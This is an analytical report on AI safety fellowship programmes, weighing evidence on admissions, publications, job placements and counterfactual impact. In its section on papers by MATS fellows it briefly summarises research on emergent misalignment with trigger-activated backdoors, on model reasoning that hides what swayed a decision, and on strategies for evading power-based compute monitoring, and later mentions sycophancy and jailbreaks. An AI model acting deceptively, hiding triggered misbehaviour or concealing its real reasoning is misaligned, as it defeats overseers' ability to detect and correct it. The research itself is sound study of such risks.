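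Statisticians can correct for range restriction by estimating what the correlation would have been among everyone. In a report on the GRE, this correction raised one correlation from 0.24 to 0.38 and another from 0.25 to 0.50. *Predictive validities* (2009) argues that the correction may make a test look better than it is, because an admissions committee only has to choose among the people who actually apply, and a test that predicts poorly among students will probably also predict poorly among applicants.

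Both points apply to the coding test. The usual correction enlarges a correlation but leaves a correlation of zero unchanged, so it would not reveal a benefit in the results from cohorts 7.0 to 9.0. However, if mentors accepted weaker coders only when they had other strengths, the results could hide a real benefit of coding skill. Applicants' scores may also have been too close together to show much, since yeedrag puts the average at 540 out of 600. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The evidence is good enough to stop preferring applicants who score 580 to those who score 540, but it does not show that MATS could admit people who cannot code, which MATS could learn only by admitting some.

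### How different are people on either side of the line?

Experienced researchers also find it hard to spot talent early. LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) includes a comparison by an anonymous senior researcher, who listed 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety, then rated how promising each had seemed at the time and seemed now. On a 10-point scale, the average change was only 0.05, so the first impressions were not biased overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

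The researcher guessed the early ratings years later, knowing how people had turned out. Hindsight usually makes a first impression seem more accurate than it was, so the real first impressions may have been noisier. A single meeting also provides less information than a modern application with tests and references. LawrenceC argues that applications provide little evidence too, and reports that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's AI doctorate were expected to spend only about ten minutes on each one.

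A long record is much more informative. *Late blooming in STEM careers 'almost never happens'* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that researchers at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań followed 320,564 scientists who had been publishing for at least 25 years. They found that very few with low output early on later reached the top of their field. But "early" meant 5 to 14 years after a first publication, and many fellowship applicants have not yet reached that stage.

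The MATS figures give a rough idea of how much this noise matters near the admission cutoff. Suppose application features explain 26% of the variation in performance, as in cohort 9.0, and both scores and performance follow a bell curve. If two applicants' scores are one standard deviation apart, the higher scorer will do better about two thirds of the time. If their scores are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, as neighbours in a ranking might be, the higher scorer will do better only about 52% of the time. The last person to get an offer and the first on the waitlist are probably very similar, so near-miss applicants could make a good comparison group for measuring a fellowship's effect.

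When MATS still accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd observed that many of those it rejected were "very proficient researchers or engineers", some with experience in AI safety. More recently, MATS gave the blogger yeedrag a work test but no offer, while Astra and ERA both offered yeedrag a place.

MATS does not have a single line, though. Each stream makes its own list, and final matches also depend on applicants' preferences among streams, so someone on the waitlist of a very popular stream may be stronger than someone with an offer from another. Also, only people near a line are similar. The 126 people with offers differed considerably, as a group, from the 2,000 or so who never made a mentor's list, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the fellowship with a large selection effect.

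### What applying costs

Yeedrag spent 4 hours on the general application for MATS's winter 2026 cohort. If all 2,200 applicants for the following summer had done the same, they would have spent 8,800 hours in total, which is more than four working years, or about 70 hours per offer. But MATS had shortened the form by then and reported that most people finished it in one to two hours, which would put the total at 2,200 to 4,400 hours.

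The later stages can take longer. Yeedrag spent another 13 hours on applications to particular streams, 2 on the coding test and 3 on a work test, for a total of 22 hours, and was rejected. If each of the 804 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026 had spent 13 hours on stream applications, that stage alone would have taken about 10,500 hours. For comparison, 120 fellows working 40 hours a week for twelve weeks put in 57,600 hours. One careful applicant's hours are weak evidence of the average, but the estimate suggests that counting only the first form leaves out much of the time applicants spend.

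Some of the time spent applying is useful in other ways. Yeedrag reused answers from the MATS form elsewhere and found ERA's interview questions valuable in themselves. Programmes can also save applicants time by accepting the same materials, as MATS and Astra did with a coding score and references. Pivotal has shortened its main form so that most people need less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor. Yeedrag spent three and a half hours on ERA's application process before receiving an offer.

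## What have fellows published?

In early 2026, MATS reported that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations. By August, it reported more than 630 researchers, 215 papers and 17,000 citations. Both reports work out to about one paper for every three people. Citations per paper rose from about 49 to 79, but the newer papers had had only months to attract citations, so most of the increase probably went to older work. The rise is therefore weak evidence that the newer papers are better.

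Other programmes count different things:

| Programme | People | Reported output |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, to August 2026 | 630+ | 215+ papers |
| Anthropic Fellows, first cohort | 10–15 | Over 80% of fellows produced papers |
| LASR Labs, 2023 | 5 teams | Workshops or conferences accepted papers from 4 teams |
| LASR Labs, 2024 | 5 teams | Workshops accepted all 5 papers |
| SPAR, to autumn 2025 | 800+ | 50+ publications |

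When Anthropic launched its fellowship, it aimed for every fellow to produce a paper as first or joint first author. In its call for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers, a looser standard. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes the figure to the first cohort, so it may describe only about a dozen authors. A later description in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* limits the claim to "one of our earlier cohorts". The rate may not hold for the 200 or more fellows Anthropic had reported by autumn 2026.

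LASR Labs requires a paper from every team, so its number of papers mostly reflects its number of teams. Acceptance by outside reviewers is more informative. Workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, accepted all five of LASR's 2024 papers. Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, but LASR says NeurIPS accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. LASR had three papers at the main conference in 2025, including one chosen for a talk, and won a best-paper award that year at a workshop of ICML, another large conference. Even if every team publishes, LASR produces only one paper for every three or four people, because that is the size of its teams. This is close to the MATS ratio, although many MATS fellows work alone.

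SPAR's publication total does not support its claim that most of its projects lead to papers or preprints with participants as co-authors. In autumn 2025, Kairos, which runs SPAR, reported 309 participants on 80 projects, or about four per project. At that rate, 800 people would have worked on about 200 projects, and 50 publications would be one for every four projects. However, recent projects had not had time to publish, and Kairos may have missed some papers.

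Counts per person are even less useful for AI Safety Camp, where one interpretability project in the tenth edition listed 23 team members and reported intermediate results.

Programmes with more governance research tend to describe projects instead of counting papers. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* counts over 200 fellows and lists their employers, but gives no number of publications. GovAI presented the projects of 36 fellows from its UK winter programme, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) did the same for 16 in Washington, but neither gives a publication rate. According to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, most fellows complete a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, though these are not necessarily published.

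### Some papers by MATS fellows

MATS keeps a public list of its research and marks the fellows among the authors. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, had one fellow among its eight authors. The researchers trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user that it was insecure. On subjects unrelated to code, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, though not consistently. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the code alone could not explain it. The researchers could also make a model misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, which would hide the problem from anyone who did not know the trigger. They could not fully explain why such narrow training had such broad effects.

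*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, had one fellow among four authors. The paper describes an automatic test for whether the reasoning a model writes out before answering omits something that affected the answer. A language model first suggests features that might sway a decision, such as an applicant's fluency in Spanish. The system then varies each feature across many applications and checks whether the decisions change by more than chance would explain. If they do, and the written reasoning does not cite the feature, the system flags a hidden bias. The researchers tried this on six models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They found biases related to Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing, none of which they had specified in advance. The test also found biases of gender, race, religion and ethnicity that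 earlier researchers had identified by hand.

Two fellows, Tom Kimpson and Emlyn Graham, worked with Mauricio Baker to study whether inspectors could use a data centre's electricity consumption to enforce an agreement limiting AI. They released two papers in October 2026. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* found that, in the worst case, power measurements could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure fell to about 6% under the strictest extra conditions, such as letting inspectors rerun declared work.

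*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, dated two weeks later, addresses a narrower question and reports more hopeful results. Training a large model makes power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. In simulations, a detection method based on this rhythm caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best hiding strategy evaded detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of the runs that used it. In small-scale training, an operator using this strategy needed 93–267% more computing to get the same result.

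### Which subjects fellows work on

For the December 2026 survey *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each by theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should work on. The findings begin with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the steps a network performs.

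Interpretability was once more prominent at MATS than its staff wanted. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and to support mentors in governance. Its recent output looks varied. Of ten entries dated October 2026 on the MATS list, only one is mainly about what happens inside models, a study of whether they can control their own internal activity. The others include the two papers on electricity, a comparison of ways to protect medical data, a test of whether AI agents can work for a requested length of time, and a paper on how AI might enable terrorism. One month's papers are a small sample, though.

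Project lists also show what mentors offered rather than what fellows finished. Each topic's share of projects depends on how the projects are labeled. One project in SPAR's spring 2026 round, on detecting deception from a model's internal signals, had three labels: alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability.

### How long papers take to appear

The best data on individual fellows come from a tracker of MATS alumni's publications. MATS's unsigned analysis *Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives the results by cohort. Of the 295 fellows it lists for cohorts 5 to 8, 203 (69%) had at least one publication.

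The tracker splits each cohort into two groups, numbered .0 and .1, and lists each person under their latest one. The .1 group appears to be fellows who took the extension. In cohort 8 it has 75 of the 96 people (78%), close to the roughly 75% who MATS says continue. One alumnus in the 2024 survey also described developing an idea "during MATS 3.1" before returning to a PhD. The table combines the two groups to give one rate per cohort.

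| Cohort | Main programme only: published | Extension: published | Whole cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| 6, summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
| 7, winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| 8, summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| 9, winter 2025–26 | – | – | 12 of 87 (14%) |

The newest cohort's rate is low (14%) mostly because its fellows had little time to publish. (A second table in the analysis gives 13 published fellows instead of 12.) According to the analysis, they had about six months, compared with about two years for cohort 6. The rate is much higher for cohort 8, which started about half a year earlier, and higher again for cohort 7. It doesn't rise further for earlier cohorts, which suggests that most fellows who are going to publish do so within about a year and a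 half. However, each cohort is made up of different people, and cohort 5 has a lower rate than cohorts 6 and 7 even though its fellows had the most time.

The tracker may also miss some people. It lists 51 fellows for cohort 5, but MATS had 63 that winter. Some of the other twelve may be listed under a later cohort because they returned for it. If none of the twelve had published, the cohort's publication rate would fall from 65% to 52%. The gap for cohort 8 is only two people.

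A 69% publication rate can be consistent with the MATS total of one paper for every three fellows, because several fellows can share a paper and each of them then has a publication. The tracker may also include papers that fellows wrote in later jobs, which MATS might leave out of its total.

Some of this output was predictable before the fellows arrived. The analysis used their application data to predict who would publish and got AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 in the four cohorts it tested, where 0.5 is chance. In cohorts 8 and 9, the best single predictor was the score reviewers had given an applicant's existing publication record. These AUCs are probably too high, because the analysis tested its predictions on the same small groups it had used to make them. Still, people who have published before are more likely to publish again, so some of the papers in the tracker might have appeared without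 MATS. Most respondents to MATS's 2024 survey, however, thought their own papers possibly or probably would not have.

### Why the extension figures mislead

In every cohort where some fellows took the extension and others left, those who took it were more likely to have published. The gap was 32 percentage points in cohort 6, where the median extension fellow had three publications and the median fellow who left had one. In cohort 8 the gap was 15 points, which could easily be due to chance because the smaller group had only 21 people.

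An extension should help because many projects need more than one summer. During the spring 2024 extension, MATS research managers also met fellows weekly and helped them prepare conference papers.

But MATS opens the extension to fellows who have shown strong research potential, according to its *Winter 2024*. If it accepts 80% of those who apply and 75% of all fellows continue, about 94 in every 100 fellows must apply and about 19 must be rejected. Those 19 would make up about three quarters of the 25 who leave after the main programme. Any difference in output between the fellows who leave and those who continue may therefore largely reflect whom MATS selected, rather than the effect of the extension.

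Selection alone could produce the cohort 6 result. Suppose 57 of its 75 fellows would have published whether or not they got an extension. If mentors and reviewers could recognise most of these fellows, they might have given them 31 of the 33 extension places. The other 26 would then have published after leaving, and the tracker would show the numbers in the table even though the extension had no effect.

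A fellow with a nearly finished paper is also easier to endorse than one whose project has failed. The paper then helps the fellow get the extension, and the tracker counts it under the extension group when it comes out. Other differences would make the extension look worse than it is. Some strong fellows leave for a job, perhaps one where they cannot publish. Some of cohort 8's extension fellows were probably also still working when the analysis came out, so their 63% is likely to rise.

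### What a count of papers leaves out

In MATS's 2024 survey, 68% of respondents said they had published alignment research during or since the programme. The most common type was a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field discusses its work, at 45%. (MATS does not specify whether this is a share of all respondents or only of those who had published.) Forum posts need not pass peer review and can range from a week's notes to a full set of experiments. Leaving them out would miss some useful research, but counting each one as equal to a conference paper overstates output. The public list of MATS research is similarly broad. It includes an essay on how to distribute wealth once AI has replaced human labour, and a website by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2025) that models when AI might surpass human abilities.

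Citations are concentrated in a minority of papers. In early 2026, MATS reported an h-index of 37, which means that 37 of its papers had at least 37 citations each and the rest had no more than 37 each. If there were 150 papers, the other 113 had at most 4,181 citations in total, so the top 37, about a quarter of the papers, received at least 3,200 of the 7,400 citations, or 43%. The true share is probably well above this minimum, which assumes that each of the less-cited papers had exactly 37. The average of 49 citations per paper is therefore a poor guide to what a typical fellow's paper achieves.

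A fellow's name on a paper also doesn't show how much of the work was theirs. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), about the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear, has 19 authors, and the MATS list marks one as a fellow. Staufer, Feng and colleagues catalogued 30 AI agents and found that most developers share little about safety; two of the nine authors were fellows. On the ten October 2026 entries, fellows account for 19 of the 56 author credits. But fellows are first author on eight of the ten, and in machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work. Most of these papers therefore look like fellows' own projects, even if a mentor suggested the question.

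Some mentors also have a record of producing influential work with whoever joins them. Owain Evans, an author of *Emergent Misalignment*, was a mentor on *Subliminal Learning*, which Anthropic lists among its fellows' projects. *Subliminal Learning* is about models passing on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data.

Independent judgements of quality are rare. PIBBSS, which recruits researchers from other disciplines, quoted one mentor's view that work from its 2024 fellowship amounted to "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". This praise is more specific and more modest than most, but the mentor was involved in the programme and PIBBSS chose which work to highlight. Conference acceptance is a better check because the reviewers have no stake in the fellowship, though they judge whether a paper is sound and original, not whether it makes AI safer.

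Counting papers also misses work that fellows never publish or that matters for other reasons. When MATS invited applications for its residency for experienced researchers, it said many of its strongest candidates had done their best work in confidential or unpublished form. A 2025 ERA fellow said the programme's staff, speakers and other fellows had a large effect on a project called *Deep Ignorance*, particularly by persuading the fellow to bring the work to the attention of people at leading AI companies. That advice would not change the number of papers counted.

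AI tools also make it harder to compare cohorts over time. LASR Labs now teaches its participants to automate parts of their research. As these tools do more of the coding and writing, a cohort could produce more papers than the one before it even if its fellows and mentoring are no better.

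## What jobs do fellows take afterwards?

Most former fellows whose later careers are known work in AI safety. Fellowships that publish a placement rate (the share of former fellows working in the field at a stated time) mostly report between 60% and 90%. These rates are hard to compare because some programmes count a PhD or a research grant as a placement while others count only full-time jobs, and several do not disclose how many people they counted.

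Two of the programmes in the table mainly teach. Talos Network prepares people for AI governance work in Europe with an eight-week reading group, a week in Brussels and, for its strongest fellows, six-month paid placements. BlueDot Impact's courses take only 25 to 40 hours, so a lower rate is to be expected.

| Programme | Date | People behind the figure | How traced | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
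| MATS, first four programmes | 2024 | 72 of about 157 | Survey | Alignment or control job or internship, or independent alignment research | 78% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | December 2024 | 18 of 36 | Survey and interviews | Full-time work on AI safety | 61% |
| MATS, alumni who finished before 2025 | 2025–26 | About 275 (estimate) | Not stated | Work on AI safety or security | 80% |
| Astra, first cohort | Undated | Not stated | Not stated | Full-time AI safety role | Over 80% |
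| Anthropic Fellows | Autumn 2026 | Past cohorts, from 200+ fellows | Not stated | Full-time safety job at Anthropic | Over 35% |
| LASR Labs | 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Work in AI safety or security | 90% |
| Talos | Late 2025 | 83 | Not stated | Role contributing directly to AI policy and safety | 70% (58 people) |
| Kairos | 2026 | Not stated | AI agent, then checks by staff | Full-time role at a core AI safety organisation | About 80 people |
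| BlueDot | Undated | Not stated | Not stated | "Impactful" role within six months | 25% |
| Pivotal | 2026 | 129 alumni | – | – | No rate, names employers |
| ERA | Undated | 200+ fellows | – | – | No rate, names employers |

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a critical review of such claims, points out that LASR Labs's 90% appears only in recruitment posts and Talos's 70% only in a donation appeal. Talos gives the numerator and denominator for its figure. LASR Labs names some employers but doesn't say how many alumni it counted, so outsiders can't check its rate.

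When recruiting in autumn 2025, MATS gave its 80% figure as the rate for alumni who had finished before 2025. One of its calls for summer 2026 kept that limit, but another dropped it. The limit matters because most of the 2025 fellows had either just left or were still on the extension, which MATS itself arranges. MATS had 446 fellows in total at that point. Subtracting the 98 from summer 2025 and roughly 73 from the previous winter leaves about 275 alumni, and 80% of 275 is 220. That fits MATS's statement that more than 200 of them work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and similar places.

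### What counts as a placement

The 78% in MATS's 2024 survey combines 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control with 29% (about 21 people) who were doing alignment research independently. Independent research can be a good career, but some people do it while looking for a job. One respondent had been applying for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Just over half of the respondents had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64%, or at most about 25 people, had accepted an offer.

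In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Ryan Kidd of MATS described the later 80% as people with permanent jobs. He added that some of them were independent researchers living on grants. He thought about 98% of alumni were employed in some capacity.

The placement rate depends heavily on what counts as a placement, as a follow-up of one small group shows. MATS contacted the 36 fellows of its spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no paid position. Six of the 18 were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs, and about three had found work at established organisations. The placement rate among the 18 was 83% if any safety work counts, 61% if only full-time safety work counts,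 and about 17% if only jobs at established organisations count.

Almost all of them had hoped to join an existing safety organisation, but few had got what they wanted. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and did so. It considered the three without paid work a partial failure of its support for people leaving the programme. It attributed such cases to a lack of back-up plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and sometimes too little technical skill or research experience.

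Anthropic's figure is narrower because it counts only fellows Anthropic hired. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows into safety work elsewhere, but gives no number. Its earlier hiring figure was over 40%, probably from its pilot cohort of 10 to 15. In a group that size, one hire more or fewer moves the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points, so the fall to 35% does not mean that later fellows were weaker. The reported share of fellows who produced a paper or other published work also fell, from over 80% to over 65%.

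Kairos (2026) used the strictest definition. It had an AI agent search for everyone in its records who now works full-time in AI safety, then had staff confirm each case and decide whether the employer was a core organisation in the field. SPAR alone has had more than 800 participants, so 80 people would be less than 10% of everyone Kairos has taught. But many of those participants were students with years of their degrees left, so comparing them with full-time fellows at MATS would be unfair to SPAR.

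BlueDot's 25% figure is the hardest to interpret. A quarter of its more than 10,000 alumni would be at least 2,500 people, but BlueDot says on the same page that only a few thousand people in the world are working to make AI go well. Either its courses have produced a large part of the field, or the 25% applies to a smaller group of graduates, or "impactful roles", which BlueDot does not define, include many jobs outside AI safety.

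All of these rates include people who already worked in AI safety when they applied. The organisers of one early alignment course estimated from application forms and CVs that 18 of 342 participants (5%) were already in the field. The share is probably higher at selective fellowships, which favour applicants with relevant research. A programme did not bring these people into the field, and some of its other participants might have found the same jobs without it.

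### The people who did not reply

MATS surveyed about 157 alumni in 2024, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those 72, 56 were working on alignment.

Of the 157 fellows, 72 answered the survey, and 56 of those were working on alignment, which gives the published placement rate of 78%. That rate is right for the whole group only if the 85 who didn't answer were as likely to be working on alignment as those who did. If they were half as likely, the rate was 57%. Based on the survey alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 were working on alignment, to 90% (141 of 157), if all of them were.

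There is reason to expect that non-respondents did worse, since someone who has left the field has less to report and less reason to help. The unsigned analysis of MATS data includes this warning about the 2025 survey, whose respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni. That survey does not provide a usable rate either, because the analysis's table puts at least 83% of respondents from every cohort at an AI safety organisation, while its commentary gives a range of 50–80% or more.

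However, the later MATS figure makes the lowest estimates unlikely. If 80% of the roughly 275 alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety, about 55 do not. Even if all 55 came from the first four programmes, 102 of the 157 people in those programmes, or 65%, would now be in the field. This assumes MATS looked up everyone instead of extrapolating from those it could reach, and MATS has not explained how it arrived at the figure.

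Non-response is an even larger problem for the extension follow-up because the group was so small. Of the 36 fellows, 18 did not reply, and 11 of those who did were working full-time on safety. The share of all fellows working full-time on safety could therefore be anywhere from 31%, if none of the non-respondents were, to 81%, if all of them were.

### Tracing alumni without asking them

Chris Clay looked up former fellows on LinkedIn instead of surveying them. In a summer project, apparently in 2025, Clay collected 647 profiles of people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. Clay chose programmes that could plausibly lead straight to a job. Tarbell and Talos concentrate on placing people in jobs, and most of the others on research.

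Clay's preliminary result was that about 80% of these people were working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. This is the only estimate that applies one method to several fellowships, and Clay has no programme to promote. The estimate is rough, though, and Clay describes it as directional. Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. The profiles include people who were still on a fellowship at the time, and about 11% of the whole group went on to another fellowship, which someone judging generously might count as working in the field.

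The bigger difficulty is that the dataset includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay estimates that it covers a third to a half of all alumni. This is roughly consistent with the programmes' own totals, as Clay found 218 of MATS's 446 fellows and 84 of ERA's 200 or more. If the dataset covers half of all alumni and 80% of those work in AI safety, the rate for all alumni could be from 40% to 90%. If it covers only a third, the range widens to 27–93%.

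A reader of Clay's results suggested that the dataset probably misses people who have left the field more often than those who stayed, because people who leave have little reason to list a fellowship their new colleagues have never heard of. Some senior researchers may also leave it off their profiles to avoid messages from strangers, which would have the opposite effect, but the reader thought this was less common.

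Clay found it encouraging that the average fellowship matched MATS's own figure of 80%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because MATS fellows make up a third of the profiles and both figures could be too high for the same reason.

### Where they work

Programmes name different employers depending on their subject. Technical programmes list AI companies, government institutes and research non-profits. For example, LASR's alumni have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, and some are doing PhDs. Talos's alumni work at the European Union's AI Office, the OECD, think tanks and national parliaments.

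ERA lists 27 of its alumni with their employers. Four are at the British and American government institutes for AI safety, and four are at GovAI. None is listed at a leading AI company, but ERA picked these people as examples of alumni working to reduce the risks of AI, so they may not be typical. Such lists also go out of date. ERA lists one person under GovAI, but its longer profile of her on the same page has her at Microsoft.

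Pivotal reports 129 alumni from seven cohorts. It says some went on to DeepMind, GovAI, the AI Security Institute or Anthropic's fellowship, which is another temporary training post.

Pay may influence which jobs fellows take. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer joining a leading AI company might earn around $350,000 a year. He put research scientists' salaries at FAR AI, a safety non-profit, at roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though he thought they might have risen. Some other non-profits pay enough to compete for junior staff, but none can offer shares.

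Some fellows create their own jobs. MATS reports that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active, which would be about 27 people. The number of start-ups must be smaller if some of them founded one together. MATS names seven organisations in its announcements (Apollo Research, Atla AI, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs) and three more in its surveys (Cadenza Labs, PRISM Eval and Decode Research). Pivotal credits its alumni with three: Catalyze Impact, Moirai and PRISM, which is also on MATS's list. Together the two programmes name twelve different organisations.

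### Do fellowships staff the companies they worry about?

A high placement rate is good only if the jobs reduce risk. Several of the largest employers of former fellows are building the most advanced AI systems, and some people in the field, like Holly Elmore in her reply to Hazell, think recruiting for these companies does harm.

One worry is that people trained in safety end up making models more capable. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. MATS later corrected the accompanying list to show three such alumni. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. One of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third worked at an incubator, helping start-ups that aim to improve AI safety. Two of the three had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Including them would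 raise the figure to three out of 74, or 4%.

Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in the dataset, around 30, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Some of them may not be improving models, since these companies also employ people in policy, security and many other roles. In MATS's extension follow-up, one of the 18 respondents had taken a technical job outside safety at such a company. These estimates are all close to 5%, but they cover some of the same people, and fellows who moved to capabilities teams may be especially reluctant to answer a survey from a safety programme.

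Far more people join the companies' safety teams. If Anthropic has hired 35% of its nearly 200 past fellows, that is close to 70 people from one programme. The objection therefore depends mostly on whether safety work inside these companies helps.

Kidd argues that it does. He thinks commercial pressure will lead someone to build very powerful AI, and that companies are more likely to adopt safety measures, or governments to require them, if researchers have already made those measures cheap. Some research questions also require the strongest models, such as whether a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. He concedes that much interpretability research can be done without them, because freely available models are now good enough.

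One Anthropic fellow, for instance, developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, from only a handful of examples. Anthropic made the method a key part of the safeguards for its more dangerous models. But safeguards like these also make it easier to release such models, which is the critics' other worry. Kidd himself says that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Researchers developed it partly for safety, and it helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. He is undecided about whether that research sped up AI more than necessary.

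Readers of Kairos's funding announcement also argued over the risk of training people who go on to do capabilities research. One, who runs a university AI safety group, thought that accidentally training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would still be worthwhile, because so few people work on safety. If there were 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, adding ten to each group would increase safety work by 10% and capabilities work by about 1%.

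Another reader replied with a hypothetical case in which AI progress requires nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, and high pay attracts plenty of people to the capabilities jobs. A shortage of safety researchers would then hold a company back, and hiring ten more would let it employ another 90 capabilities researchers productively. The two readers disagree about whether safety work limits how fast companies can go, and placement figures cannot settle that. The second reader wanted programmes to encourage people to leave jobs where they think they are making things worse, and doubted that the field had a good record of doing so.

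Fellows' motives are somewhat reassuring. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated the median MATS fellow 8 out of 10 for commitment to reducing the risks of AI, where 5 described someone who might switch to other work if this became too inconvenient. But mentors gave those ratings before the fellows had spent years at a company and had colleagues, shares and a salary to lose. To find out whether they stay committed, researchers would have to follow the same people from team to team. One reader asked Clay to at least break the numbers down by company and role, and Clay offered to go back to the data.

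## Would the fellows have done it anyway?

Some would have, but nobody has measured how many. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not attend. The direct evidence is former participants' opinions about their own careers and two studies that tried to trace people and judge what had changed them. Both studies cover programmes that are much easier to enter than MATS, and they suggest that roughly 5 to 10% of participants went into AI safety because of the programme. None of the selective fellowships in the audit has published a comparable estimate.

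### What alumni say about their own papers

In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS asked how the programme had contributed to their publications. Of those who answered, 78% thought their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not exist without the programme. Ten percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better. These figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently give several answers. Only 68% of the 72 respondents, about 49 people, had published any alignment research, so the 78% probably represents about 38 people.

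Combining "possibly" and "probably" in the 78% obscures how many publications depended on MATS. Someone who sees a 25% chance that a paper would not exist without MATS can honestly answer "possibly", even though they believe it would most likely have appeared anyway. Suppose "possibly" means a 25% chance and "probably" means 75%. MATS could then expect credit for about 20% of the publications if everyone in the 78% had chosen "possibly", or about 59% if they had all chosen "probably". MATS did not publish the split, so on these assumptions the share could be anywhere in that range.

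The survey question was also about a particular publication. A mentor often supplies the topic, so it is almost trivially true that a fellow would not have written that paper elsewhere. The same person might have spent the summer on a different paper, in a PhD programme or with a small grant, but the survey did not cover that possibility. Nearly half of the alumni reported a LessWrong post, which is easier to produce without a fellowship than a conference paper is.

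Respondents seem to have used the answer options loosely. One had organised two conferences on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that some researchers apply to neural networks. This person ticked three answers: probably no version of the conferences would have happened without MATS, MATS sped them up by less than six months, and MATS sped them up by more than six months. These cannot all be true of one event, but they might make sense if the two conferences had different histories.

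Former fellows are probably bad at judging what they would have done without the fellowship. They have no memories of the grant they would have applied for or the collaborator they would have met, so it is easy to imagine that they would have done nothing. In practice, many people keep trying after a first application. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, an unsigned MATS analysis, reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 (26%) had applied to MATS before. Its overview adds that returning applicants do better than newcomers, mostly because more of them get through the early stages. Some had presumably improved in the meantime without MATS. Others may have been strong candidates who came close the first time, and those who gave up after a rejection are missing from the count.

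Respondents may also have overstated the programme's effect out of politeness, since the organisation asking the question had paid and housed them, and 39% of them still wanted job recommendations. But they could also have understated it, because people like to credit their own ability, and a fellow cannot see that an employer agreed to an interview only because MATS was on the application. The unsigned analysis of a later MATS survey treats such answers as evidence about the upper limit of the programme's impact, though the true impact could be higher if fellows understated it.

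Impact investors and social-finance organisations have also come to rely on surveys of how beneficiaries feel about a programme, according to *The Impact Sector is Confusing Satisfaction with Impact* (Taborda Burgos, Bouchot and Hansen, 2026). Such surveys are cheap, and more rigorous evaluations often take more time and money than these organisations can spare.

Founders' accounts are more specific than multiple-choice survey answers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told MATS in the 2024 survey that Apollo would not exist without the programme. A quotation that MATS used to recruit for summer 2026 says only that this is "almost certainly" true. The founder of Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to AI safety, found the question "very hard to say", but thought that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway and that MATS had probably accelerated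 it by more than a year. Cadenza Labs answered that probably no version of the company would have existed without MATS, and PRISM Eval that possibly none would have. Founders know how they met their co-founders and where the idea came from, so their answers deserve more weight than a guess about whether a paper would have been written anyway. However, they are also the alumni with the most striking stories, and MATS selected which ones to print.

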